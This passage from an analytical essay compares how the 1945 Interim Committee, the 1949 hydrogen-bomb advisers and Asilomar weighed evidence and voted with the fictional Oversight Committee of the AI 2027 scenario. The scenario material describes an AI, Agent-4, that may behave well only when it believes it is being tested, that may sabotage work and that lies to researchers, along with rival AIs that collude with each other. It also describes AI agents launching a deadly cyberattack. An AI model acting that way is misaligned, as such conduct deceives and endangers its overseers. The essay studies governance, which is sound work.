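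Military intelligence wouldn't have settled the matter for the physicists. According to Morton, Allied intelligence put the Japanese army at five million men, two million of them in the home islands. Analysts didn't expect blockade or bombing alone to produce unconditional surrender before the invasion date. But they also thought Japan might surrender at any time, depending on the terms, and that it would accept only terms that let it keep the emperor. In late May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, had already proposed that Truman assure Japan it could do so. A panel that knew all this could have asked whether to change the terms before using the bomb, instead of only comparing the bomb with a demonstration.

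The best evidence that Japan was trying to end the war came too late for the June 1 recommendation. Japanese officials first approached the Soviet ambassador in Tokyo on June 3, and he was noncommittal. The approach that American codebreakers could follow, through Japan's ambassador in Moscow, began only at the end of June. Those messages showed that Japan wanted Soviet mediation but still rejected unconditional surrender. The committee can't be blamed for not considering them on June 1, but someone could have asked it to reconsider in the more than a month that remained before Hiroshima. In a July 2 memo sent directly to Truman, Stimson proposed a warning to Japan and said he thought that allowing a constitutional monarchy would make Japan much more likely to accept.

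Nobody could have told the committee for certain whether Japan would surrender on better terms. But the government already had the information that would have helped most, on radiation and on the alternatives to invasion. That information didn't reach the advisers, partly because of secrecy and partly because nobody thought it was their business.

### How well the GAC understood the Super

The General Advisory Committee (GAC) was much better informed. At its meeting of October 29 and 30, 1949, it heard from George Kennan, the counselor of the State Department, and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It also met General Lauris Norstad, Admiral William Parsons, a Dr. Henderson from the AEC's intelligence staff, and the chairmen of the Military Liaison Committee and the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group. The AEC's commissioners consulted closely with it. Several members had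 helped build the atomic bomb, so they could judge the physics for themselves.

The committee was considering a design in which an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. Deuterium is difficult to ignite, so the bomb would almost certainly need some tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. The committee said the remaining work was to produce the tritium, reduce the "very great uncertainties" in the theory, engineer a promising design, and then test whether an atomic bomb would ignite the mixture.

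The committee thought no experiment short of an actual explosion would add much to anyone's confidence in a particular design. No laboratory could reproduce the temperatures and pressures beside an exploding atomic bomb, and those conditions were too unfamiliar to rely on theory. More calculation would help but could not be decisive. A single failed test wouldn't settle the question either, because it might take many tests to produce a working design or to show that none was possible.

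The members still forecast that an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years." The majority estimated that the weapon would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs but damage only 20 to 100 times the area. Those figures fit the standard rule that the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy. Area grows with the square of the radius, so it grows roughly with energy to the power of two-thirds. A hundredfold increase in energy gives about 22 times the area, and a thousandfold increase gives 100 times. Because area grows more slowly than energy, the committee couldn't be sure that the Super would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs, though this was only one reason for its uncertainty.

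The forecast proved accurate. On November 1, 1952, almost exactly three years after the meeting, the United States set off a device that released energy equal to about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. The device weighed around 80 tons and needed refrigeration to keep its deuterium liquid, so it was not yet a usable weapon. But in March 1954, within the forecast's five years, the United States tested a far more compact device with solid fuel. The committee could not have known how the problem would be solved, because the successful devices used a design invented in 1951.

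The 1954 explosion also supports the committee's point about testing. Its designers had far more theory and experience than anyone had in 1949, but the explosion was roughly two and a half times as large as they had predicted. It released energy equal to about 15 million tons of TNT because part of the fuel reacted in a way they had not expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.

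It is less clear how much the technical doubts influenced the GAC's advice. The committee wrote that its reasons for opposing a high-priority program came "in large part" from the technical nature of the Super. But in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Oppenheimer said the members had objected because they disliked the weapon, not because nobody could make it. He was testifying at a hearing over his security clearance, where his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him. Blaming the physics would have been safer, so his explanation is fairly credible. The majority's statement also supports his account, because it began with the danger to mankind and raised the technical doubts only near the end.

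The majority could learn whether the Super worked only by building one. They thought mankind would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon was feasible, at least until world opinion changed.

### The missing data at Asilomar

The biologists had little trouble with secrecy. Their science was open, and anyone at Asilomar could question the people who did the experiments. The Stanford patent application was an exception, but it concerned who might profit, not whether the bacteria were dangerous.

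There was almost no data on the danger. In its July 1974 letter, the Berg group acknowledged that its concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk." To start an epidemic, an altered bacterium would have to escape from the laboratory, survive in people, spread or pass on its new genes, and then cause disease. If the estimate for each of these four steps could be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate for the whole sequence could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Some evidence suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, but those bacteria didn't carry the new genes.

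The obvious test was to put genes from a tumor virus into bacteria and see whether exposed animals got cancer. But the letter had asked scientists to defer experiments that put animal virus DNA into bacteria, and researchers did not carry out the main safety tests until later in the decade. An indefinite pause on all the research would have prevented anyone from collecting the evidence needed to end it. The Berg group saw this problem and asked the National Institutes of Health to set up a committee whose duties would include overseeing experiments on the hazards. Asilomar's graded precautions also helped, because they allowed more work to resume in suitable laboratories.

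The safety plan at Asilomar also depended partly on researchers using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, but nobody had made a suitable strain yet. The participants were therefore relying on a safeguard whose effectiveness they could not have checked, even with a better briefing. A laboratory led by Roy Curtiss, who had argued for tighter restrictions, produced the first suitable strain in 1976.

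### What an inspector inside OpenBrain could have learned

An independent inspector inside OpenBrain could have told the officials about the safety team's memo in September, before it leaked to the *New York Times*. The officials would also have had someone other than the company's executives to explain it. The inspector would have needed the freedom to report at once, because Agent-4 makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week.

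An inspector with access to Agent-4's ordinary work could also have compared that work with the model's behavior in tests. A difference would have suggested that Agent-4 could tell tests from ordinary work and behaved well only when it thought someone was checking. No difference would have proved little, because sabotage too subtle to notice in a test could also go unnoticed in ordinary work. The inspector still could not have told the committee for certain that Agent-4 was misaligned, because nobody at OpenBrain knew.

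## What each body believed about its rivals

In AI 2027, the main argument against a slowdown is that OpenBrain could lose its two-month lead over DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The briefers think only sabotage or a hurried treaty could protect that lead. An inspector could have told the Oversight Committee more about Agent-4, OpenBrain's AI, but nothing about DeepCent.

That argument depends on more than how many months DeepCent is behind. DeepCent would also have to keep going if OpenBrain stopped, and coming second would have to be worse than the risk of keeping Agent-4. The committees of 1945 and 1949 had to make similar guesses about the Soviet Union, and we now know a good deal about what the Soviets were doing.

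### DeepCent's two months

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. AI 2027 gives China about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, partly in smuggled and older chips. China then closes the gap by merging its best AI researchers into a group led by DeepCent and, in early 2027, using spies to steal the weights of Agent-2, two generations before Agent-4.

DeepCent is close behind OpenBrain partly because it has work stolen from OpenBrain, so it should slow down somewhat when there is nothing new to steal. Nobody in the briefing asks how DeepCent would do against better security and with no new American model to copy.

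The briefers also treat OpenBrain's two-month lead as something it either has or loses, but the committee could sacrifice a few weeks of it. If all progress at OpenBrain stopped for three weeks, it would still be almost six weeks ahead. In the slowdown ending, researchers catch Agent-4 lying fairly quickly, so a short suspension might have been enough. But at Agent-4's speed, three weeks equal about three years of ordinary algorithmic progress, which is a lot to ask executives to give up when the evidence is circumstantial.

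In both endings of AI 2027, DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and it makes a deal with its American counterpart. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what would happen in China. But if OpenBrain can't tell whether its AI is loyal, a company that is two months behind and in a hurry probably can't either. China could therefore build superintelligence first without its leaders controlling it.

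### What a measured gap leaves out

A real committee could easily misjudge the gap between two countries' AI companies. The simplest way to measure it is to compare their released models, but that leaves out unreleased ones, such as Agent-4 in AI 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues allowed for unreleased models when they compared two real ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They thought the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for a long time and must have had something as good as R1 well before o1's release. Release dates can also overstate the gap, since Chinese companies can hold back their best models too.

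A comparison of models doesn't show how many copies each company can run. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of OpenBrain's chips would get much less out of it. A two-month gap also matters more when progress is faster, so the Oversight Committee couldn't be reassured by a gap that had stayed the same length for a year.

### How long the American monopoly would last

In 1945 the United States was at war with Japan, but its rival was the Soviet Union, and Stimson's advisers disagreed widely about how soon the Soviets would have a bomb. In September 1944 Bush and Conant had warned Stimson that any nation with good scientific and technical resources could reach America's position in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviets would need 20 years. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the June 1 meeting with industrial executives convinced the Interim Committee that America led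 by three to ten years in production facilities.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Bush and Conant's estimate was very close. They had estimated when a rival could reach the position America held in September 1944, about ten months before its own first test. If the Soviets had then needed the same ten months, they would have tested between the middle of 1948 and the middle of 1949.

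Most official American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb were too late. According to War on the Rocks, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date, and Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement. The Joint Chiefs expected a bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarizes a book by the historian Michael Gordin. Only the Air Force got the date right. A CIA history of the failure mentions an estimate dated August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

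Accounts differ on how well scientists predicted the first Soviet atomic bomb. In his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York writes that most atomic scientists had expected it to take four or five years. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, counts scientists, generals and politicians among those who failed to predict it. York was a nuclear physicist writing 30 years later, and he may have remembered mainly his colleagues' better guesses.

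Groves misjudged the Soviets partly because he had overseen the building of the American plants and didn't believe that Soviet industry could give scientists the same support. But Soviet engineers did very well with what they had. Other forecasters missed that about 40% of the world's known uranium reserves lay inside the Soviet Union. The Soviets also had spies in Groves's project, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

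The committee's estimate that the Soviets would have a bomb in three to ten years included the right answer, but the range was too wide to settle any decision. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a letter from Conant to Bush that May. Conant wanted an all-out research program on what he called the "super-duper," presumably the hydrogen bomb, and an equally urgent push for an international armament commission. He thought there were about five to ten years to do both. On May 31 Byrnes proposed going ahead as fast as possible to stay in front while trying to improve relations with Moscow, and the others generally agreed. Someone could have accepted that plan whether they expected a Soviet bomb in three years or ten.

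### Why the GAC thought America could hold back

By October 1949 the Soviets had the atomic bomb, and the General Advisory Committee (GAC) had to consider whether they would soon have a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The majority wrote that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce one within a decade. It also argued that even if they could, an American project would not deter them, and that if they used a Super, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for retaliation as a Super. Fermi and Rabi, who wrote separately, agreed about retaliation and added that the United States could very probably detect a Soviet test.

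This argument is better than any that OpenBrain's worried researchers offer about China, because it covers the case in which the rival goes ahead anyway. But it depends on an old atomic bomb still being able to destroy a city after the enemy builds a bigger one, and last year's AI may be no defense against a superintelligence.

The forecast was too reassuring. On August 12, 1953, less than four years after the meeting, the Soviets set off a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and had a yield equal to a few hundred thousand tons of TNT. In November 1955 they tested a true superbomb, in which a small atomic explosion ignites a much larger fusion explosion, with a yield equal to a few million tons. The majority wasn't strictly wrong, because it had denied only that success within a decade was certain, but few readers would have expected success within about six years.

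The committee was right that an American project would not deter the Soviets, because they had already started. A group under Yakov Zeldovich had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1946 (Gorelik 2020, *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*). In June 1948 the Soviet government added a second group, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, it did so because Fuchs's information was so detailed that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort. No such effort existed, and American work on the Super had never had a very high priority.

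The yields of the bombs also support the GAC's position on retaliation. In November 1952 the United States tested King, an atomic bomb with no fusion fuel that yielded 500 kilotons. York estimates that the Soviet superbomb of 1955 had about a fifth of the power of America's 15-megaton explosion of 1954, or about 3 megatons, six times the yield of King. Because damaged area grows more slowly than energy, the Soviet bomb would have damaged only about 3.3 times the area, and the United States could have answered it with four bombs like King.

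### York's counterfactual

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the GAC's advice. He was an unlikely defender of that advice because he had been the first director of Livermore, the laboratory the government opened to compete with Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

He assumes that the United States gives up the Super in early 1950 but does everything else the GAC recommended. It improves its atomic bombs and continues research on "boosters," atomic bombs that burn a little fusion fuel to raise their efficiency. The Soviets continue their own program anyway. The Americans still test King, their largest bomb, by November 1952, and perhaps earlier, because the actual test series had to wait for the more complicated superbomb device. So when the Soviets test their partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, they catch up with King but don't pass it.

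In York's scenario, the Americans learn immediately that the Soviet bomb used fusion, and they start a crash program. In reality they needed 33 months to get from Truman's announcement to their first superbomb test. At about the same pace, a program that began in August 1953 would have produced a test in April 1956. York thinks they would probably have been faster, with September 1955 as the earliest date, because by 1953 they would have had more theory, results from booster tests and fully working electronic computers, none of which was available in 1950.

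The date when the Soviets would have tested their own superbomb remains uncertain. York thinks they would most probably have taken until 1957 or 1958, because they would have had no American superbomb as evidence that a better design existed. In his worst plausible case, they would have tested it on the same date as they actually did.

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
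|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton atomic bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb with some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American position | Three years ahead | About nine months to three years ahead | Two months ahead to five months behind |

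So even in the bad case, the United States would have been about five months behind. York doesn't think that would have mattered, since a country typically needs several years to turn a prototype into a large stock of weapons, and America had more production capacity. He also thinks a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power, and they were more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin had been. York gives this much better outcome much less than an even chance but thinks it was worth some risk.

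### How well York's argument holds up

York wrote two decades before the Soviet nuclear archives began to open, and the later evidence is mixed. His most probable case holds only if the American test of November 1952 helped the Soviets. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the fallout from that test may well have given them the key to the design, that the fusion fuel burns while strongly compressed. The British did learn this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

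In *The spark of the Super*, Chadwick (2026) holds that the Soviets developed the superbomb independently, as does Gorelik. Even so, knowing that such a bomb was possible could have helped them. According to Gorelik, they didn't abandon Zeldovich's design, a dead end, until the end of 1953, and they found a working one afterward. This is consistent with York's delay but doesn't prove it, so it seems safer to rely on his worst case.

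But events could have gone worse than York's worst case, which gives the Americans a warning in August 1953, more than two years before the Soviet superbomb. If the Soviets had instead surprised them with a superbomb that month, York's dates would have put the United States 25 to 32 months behind.

That was plausible. Fuchs had passed on a 1946 idea for compressing the fuel with radiation, and Zeldovich failed to see its potential. In March 1949 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the Soviet nuclear project, refused to let the leader of Sakharov's group read the intelligence reports. Gorelik thinks Sakharov was ready to grasp the idea and calls the refusal good luck for humanity.

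In 1952, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, two of the physicists who knew the American program best, argued in secret about how far the Soviets might have got with the hydrogen bomb. Bethe thought that the successful design was largely an accidental discovery, and that a more public American effort would only force the Soviets to work harder. Teller, the Super's leading advocate and one of the design's inventors, replied that it was a fairly slight change to ideas that Fuchs had heard in 1946, and warned that the Soviets might be well ahead. The Soviets did spend years on the old design, as Bethe had hoped, but Teller was right that they were doing other work too.

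Sakharov eventually took Teller's side. In 1989 he wrote that Stalin and Beria would not have given up the weapon under any circumstances. They would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have exploited it at once. Sakharov knew the Soviet program from the inside, though he could only infer what Stalin would have done. His testimony is strong evidence against the GAC majority's hope of limiting war by example, but it doesn't refute York, who assumed from the start that the Soviets would not hold back.

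McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, accepted York's technical case but disagreed with him about the politics. In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, he argued that any president would have suffered severe political damage if the United States had stayed out and the Soviets had then seemed to break through. A five-month lag might have ruined a president even if it made no military difference. Leaders who know this have a reason to race even when they could safely wait.

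Bundy thought that the best option was a ban on thermonuclear tests, which nobody proposed to Truman. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing it when they suggested an international pledge. Neither country could be sure that it had a superbomb without testing one, and each could detect the other's tests without entering its territory, so the Americans would not have had to trust Stalin. Bundy argued that someone should have tried, though he didn't claim that Stalin would have agreed. The Oversight Committee has no option this simple, because training an AI leaves no fallout to detect. The agreement in *AI 2040* therefore needs auditors in the data centers.

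### Why competition did not break the biologists' pause

Fredrickson describes molecular biologists as highly competitive, and more anxious about staying ahead of their rivals than about the microbes they handled. Yet no laboratory is known to have broken the pause between July 1974 and February 1975.

The biologists were competing for credit, which scientists get by publishing. Anyone who secretly did one of the deferred experiments would have had to admit it to claim the discovery. A secret discovery would have done little for a biologist's career, whereas a government can use a secret bomb and OpenBrain can use a secret AI.

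Waiting also required little sacrifice, since the pause covered only certain experiments. The Berg group's letter had called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the pause would be reviewed. Even Cohen and Boyer, who had the most obvious head start, had signed it. Falling seven months behind would have hurt a laboratory that stopped alone, but no laboratory would fall behind if they all stopped.

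A few institutions funded much of the work, which made ignoring the pause riskier. Most molecular biologists were in the United States, where the National Institutes of Health was a major funder. It also gave grants to European laboratories, including those of François Jacob and Jacques Monod at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. The Medical Research Council largely funded the half-dozen leading British laboratories. Scientists who ignored the pause could expect their next grant applications to be reviewed by the people who had called for it.

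None of this applied to a government working in secret. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden network of institutes that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Its scientists did not depend on publication or American grants. The Asilomar organizers had set military uses aside and did not assess any such rival. The seven-month pause probably made little difference to a Soviet program that had barely begun.

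## How each body deliberated and counted votes

AI 2027 gives the arguments put to the Oversight Committee and its 6–4 vote, but not what the members said to each other before voting. We know a fair amount about the discussions in the real bodies, but those bodies hardly ever counted votes.

### How the Interim Committee agreed

Arthur Compton, a scientific adviser to the Interim Committee, later remembered that throughout the morning of May 31, 1945, the use of the atomic bomb had seemed a foregone conclusion.

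That day Ernest Lawrence suggested a demonstration, which might persuade Japan to surrender without the bombing of a city. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* gives the group's reasons for rejecting it: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration could make the first attack less of a shock. People who were there recalled that much of this conversation took place over lunch and lasted perhaps ten minutes.

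Ten minutes wasn't enough to separate the good objections from the weak ones. The worries about prisoners and the plane applied only if Japan knew about the demonstration in advance and could reach the site. An explosion in an American desert before foreign observers would have avoided both problems, although the bomb could still have been a dud.

After more discussion of targets and their effects, Stimson announced the conclusion that the United States could give no warning and should not concentrate on a civilian area, but should try to make a deep impression on as many people as possible. The minutes record "general agreement." Conant suggested a war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses, and Stimson agreed. The next day Byrnes proposed the formal recommendation, and the committee agreed. Stimson took it to Truman on June 6.

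Many committees decide by having the chairman state what he thinks everyone has agreed. Anyone who disagrees has to speak up. This saves time, but the minutes don't show whether a silent member had serious doubts. Bard, for example, raised no recorded objection on June 1 but dissented later that month.

### The Franck Report and the panel's reply

On June 2 Compton told scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory what the committee had concluded, and they decided to offer a second opinion. The physicist James Franck chaired their group, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, and they finished their report on June 11.

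Franck's group cared mostly about what would happen after the war. They argued that the United States could not keep the science secret, so other countries would build bombs too. Only international control could prevent an arms race, which would require trust between governments. Other governments would find it hard to trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning. The group therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. They didn't rule out using the bomb on Japan afterward, if Japan rejected an ultimatum and the other allied nations approved.

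Compton forwarded the report with a covering note, in which he pointed out that the group had not considered the lives that using the bomb might save, or the possibility that the world would not take the danger seriously unless the bomb was used. These criticisms were reasonable, but they meant that readers saw a rebuttal before they saw the report.

The Scientific Panel replied on June 16. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that their fellow scientists' opinions were "not unanimous." According to the panel, those who wanted a purely technical demonstration wished to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using the bomb right away would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted to save American lives through immediate military use. They also thought this would improve international relations, because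 they were more concerned with preventing war than with eliminating one weapon. The panel felt closer to this second group.

The summary is fair but incomplete. The panel then rejected a demonstration, saying it could propose none "likely to bring an end to the war." But Franck's group wanted a demonstration chiefly to make an international agreement possible, so even if the panel was right that one wouldn't end the war, it hadn't answered the group's main argument.

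The panel took international relations seriously. Its first recommendation was to tell not only Britain but also the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite their suggestions for cooperation. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its plan for the bombing. It also concluded that Truman should mention to the Soviets at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new weapon, which fell well short of the panel's recommendation to invite suggestions.

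Oppenheimer alone signed the reply, "For the Panel," so Interim Committee members who read only it could not tell whether or how the four men had divided. Compton later wrote that Lawrence had been the last of them to give up hope of a demonstration.

### The GAC's report and its two annexes

Eight members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC) considered the hydrogen bomb, or Super, in October 1949. Lee DuBridge, one of the eight, later testified that Oppenheimer asked each member for his view and gave his own only after everyone else had spoken. DuBridge remembered that they had different reasons but reached essentially the same conclusion.

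The General Advisory Committee put whatever its members all agreed on into the main report and attached their separate opinions as annexes. On the proposal to develop the Super with high priority, the committee wrote that "no member of the Committee was willing to endorse this proposal." All eight members hoped the weapon's development could be avoided, were reluctant to see the United States take the lead in it, and thought it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. The words "at the present moment" probably helped them agree, because a member who might change his mind in a year could still sign.

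The members disagreed about how far the United States should bind itself. Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley and Oppenheimer wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce a Super. In their annex they argued that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They wrote that the weapon's power had no inherent limit, so it might become "a weapon of genocide." They were alarmed by the possible global effects of radioactivity from even a few such bombs. They expected the bomb to turn world opinion against the United States and hoped that renouncing it would set an example that limited war.

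Fermi and Rabi wrote separately, in even stronger language. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and thought nobody could justify its use on any ethical ground that respected human beings, even those in an enemy country. But their commitment was weaker. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge, and according to the main report, some members would make America's renunciation depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi did not specify in their annex what the United States should do if the Soviets refused.

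The division also affected the committee's recommendation on neutron-producing reactors, which could make tritium for the Super. The majority wanted the AEC and its contractors to understand that these reactors were not a step toward building the weapon.

The scientists opposed a crash program 8–0 and favored renouncing the weapon unconditionally 6–2. A president who heard only the 8–0 result might have thought all the scientists would oppose the Super whatever the Soviets did. If he heard only the 6–2 result, he might have thought Fermi and Rabi favored building it. The Oversight Committee's 6–4 vote likewise leaves unclear what its minority wanted.

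### Seaborg's letter and Oppenheimer's influence

Glenn Seaborg, the GAC's ninth member, was in Europe during the meeting. On October 14, two weeks earlier, he had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge American effort on the Super but had been unable to conclude that the country should not make one. He said he would need to hear some good arguments before he had the courage to recommend against it.

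The committee was less united than it looked. Its October 1949 report mentions Seaborg's absence but not his letter, in which he leaned toward developing the hydrogen bomb. At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer testified that there had been no communication with Seaborg. The government's lawyer then produced the letter, and Oppenheimer said he had forgotten it. This damaged him badly, though the letter could hardly have changed the committee's advice. Seaborg had written it without hearing the discussion, and even a firm vote from him would have made the result 8–1. His position is a little surprising, since in 1945 he had signed the Franck Report while Fermi and Oppenheimer recommended using the bomb on Japan.

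The letter became part of a larger accusation that Oppenheimer had led the opposition to the hydrogen bomb and persuaded other scientists to join it. The accusation has some basis. He was the chairman and the best-known man in the room, he had received Seaborg's letter, and the others had worked with him for years and might have guessed his opinion before he gave it.

But the evidence that Oppenheimer steered the committee is fairly weak. In a letter to Conant on October 21, he doubted that the bomb would work or that anything faster than an oxcart could deliver it, but he also wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. Conant was already firmly against it, and he seems to have influenced Oppenheimer at least as much as Oppenheimer influenced him.

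Some opinions changed during the meeting. David Lilienthal, the AEC chairman, wrote in his diary that Fermi at first thought the country should develop the weapon and treat its use as a separate question. Rabi expected the government to go ahead regardless. By the end of the second day both had condemned the weapon, but they declined to sign the statement that Oppenheimer signed, so any attempt he made to control the committee failed with them.

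### A show of hands at Asilomar

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 was far larger than the other bodies, so it couldn't ask each participant in turn. The organizers had divided the technical work among panels, and the conference's clearest written dissent came from one of them. On the second day the virus panel recommended letting most experiments with animal virus DNA proceed under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderately risky tumor viruses. All the panel's members signed the recommendation except Andrew Lewis, the virologist whom Watson had confronted in 1971.

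Lewis alone wrote a minority report. He accepted the same moderate-risk laboratories but wanted the experiments to wait until someone had developed safer vectors, the viruses or loops of DNA that carry new genes into a cell. According to Fredrickson, he held his position more steadily than any other cautious participant. The next day the panel issued an amended report with eight signatures and no dissent. The report now endorsed weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories for experiments that put viral or animal genes into bacteria, which gave Lewis part of what he had asked for. A committee that simply counted votes would have outvoted him and left the text unchanged.

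That evening three lawyers addressed the conference. Daniel Singer reminded the scientists that the public was paying for their research and would expect a say in it. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told them to expect some regulation and restrictions. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how courts might hold them liable if someone got hurt. An injured person suing for negligence would have to show that a laboratory had been careless, but under strict liability the laboratory might have to pay even if it had been careful. Dworkin added that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules, because laboratories are workplaces.

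Fredrickson thinks these warnings made the scientists more determined to agree, so that the world would see them finish what they had started. Some participants may have voted for the rules because they thought them sensible, and others because they feared that Congress or the Labor Department would write worse ones.

The organizers stayed up that night drafting a statement in six sections. Each participant had a copy when the last session opened at 8:30 the next morning, and Berg had to finish by noon. When someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, he said he would prefer something more informal. Brenner, another of the organizers, soon forced a vote anyway by asking the room to react to a single sentence stating that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that the pause was over. The response was overwhelmingly favorable.

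Agreeing on the details was harder. People tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor, and one man shouted that the organizers had "prostituted" his working group's statement. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for all those in favor of the draft as a provisional statement. Stanley Cohen protested that he couldn't support wording he hadn't seen. Berg then asked for those opposed, and one observer counted about four hands.

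Fredrickson names five people who voted no or later said they had: Cohen, Watson, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. He does not name Lewis. Watson had signed the letter that began the pause, but he now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions like those the plasmid panel had proposed. Lederberg had said he worried that Congress might turn the panel's recommendations into law. So some of the best-known opposition came from people who thought the rules went too far.

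The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, though the usual count of journalists is 16. That leaves 134 people who might have voted, and five opposing votes would be just under 4% of them. Fredrickson gives no count of the hands in favor, so we can't tell how many people abstained or had already left.

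A show of hands also encourages agreement, because everyone can see who is holding out. A secret ballot might well have turned up more than five opponents, though it seems very unlikely to have reversed the result.

The text they voted on was also not final. Berg and colleagues write that the participants never discussed the fifth section, a proposal intended mainly for American institutions, and that the organizers later dropped it from the statement. The conference agreed that the organizers would revise the rest to reflect the votes and any written comments that arrived afterward. Cohen had a point about the wording, but 134 people could not edit a document together in one morning, and their objections and votes at least gave the organizers a basis for revising it.

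### Simulated committees

Several groups have asked people to act out decisions about dangerous AI. The exercises closest in size to the Oversight Committee were run by RAND, an American research organization. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario, beginning in the spring of 2025, with 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. In each two-hour session, the players acted as senior national security officials, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, and had to recommend to the president how to respond.

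In the first half, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, robots and infrastructure, 26 people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought they could not do both, so they also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as better protecting critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centers.

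Locking Agent-4's shared memory, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, is much closer to what the RAND players had in mind than the chief executive's compromise is, because it makes a disloyal AI less dangerous and does relatively little harm if the AI is loyal. The compromise is not a step of this kind, because extra training may only teach a scheming AI to hide better.

The RAND exercises give little reason to expect a frightening incident to make a committee want slower AI. In all four sessions, the players wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. But in all four, at least some also wanted plans to develop AI quickly for cyberdefense, even after an AI had caused the disaster. Smith and colleagues report themes and disagreements, not votes, and they never asked the players to choose between racing and slowing down. Of the 50 players, 33 were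 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials.

Later exercises used similar numbers of people. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In all of these exercises the harm has already begun, whereas the Oversight Committee has to act on a suspicion, which is probably harder.

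The game Intelligence Rising comes closer to the choice between racing and slowing down. Players form four teams, two governments and two technology companies. On each turn, a team decides how to use its research effort and picks up to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then reveals the results to everyone at once. A team that wants to slow down must therefore do so before it knows whether its rivals are slowing down too.

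Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 of these games in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, covering almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. They concluded that races destabilized the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Agreements between teams came up repeatedly, and so did doubts about whether they would hold. These findings fit the fears of OpenBrain's executives quite well. But the evidence is the reflections of three senior facilitators, and the game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so it isn't a neutral test of how people behave.

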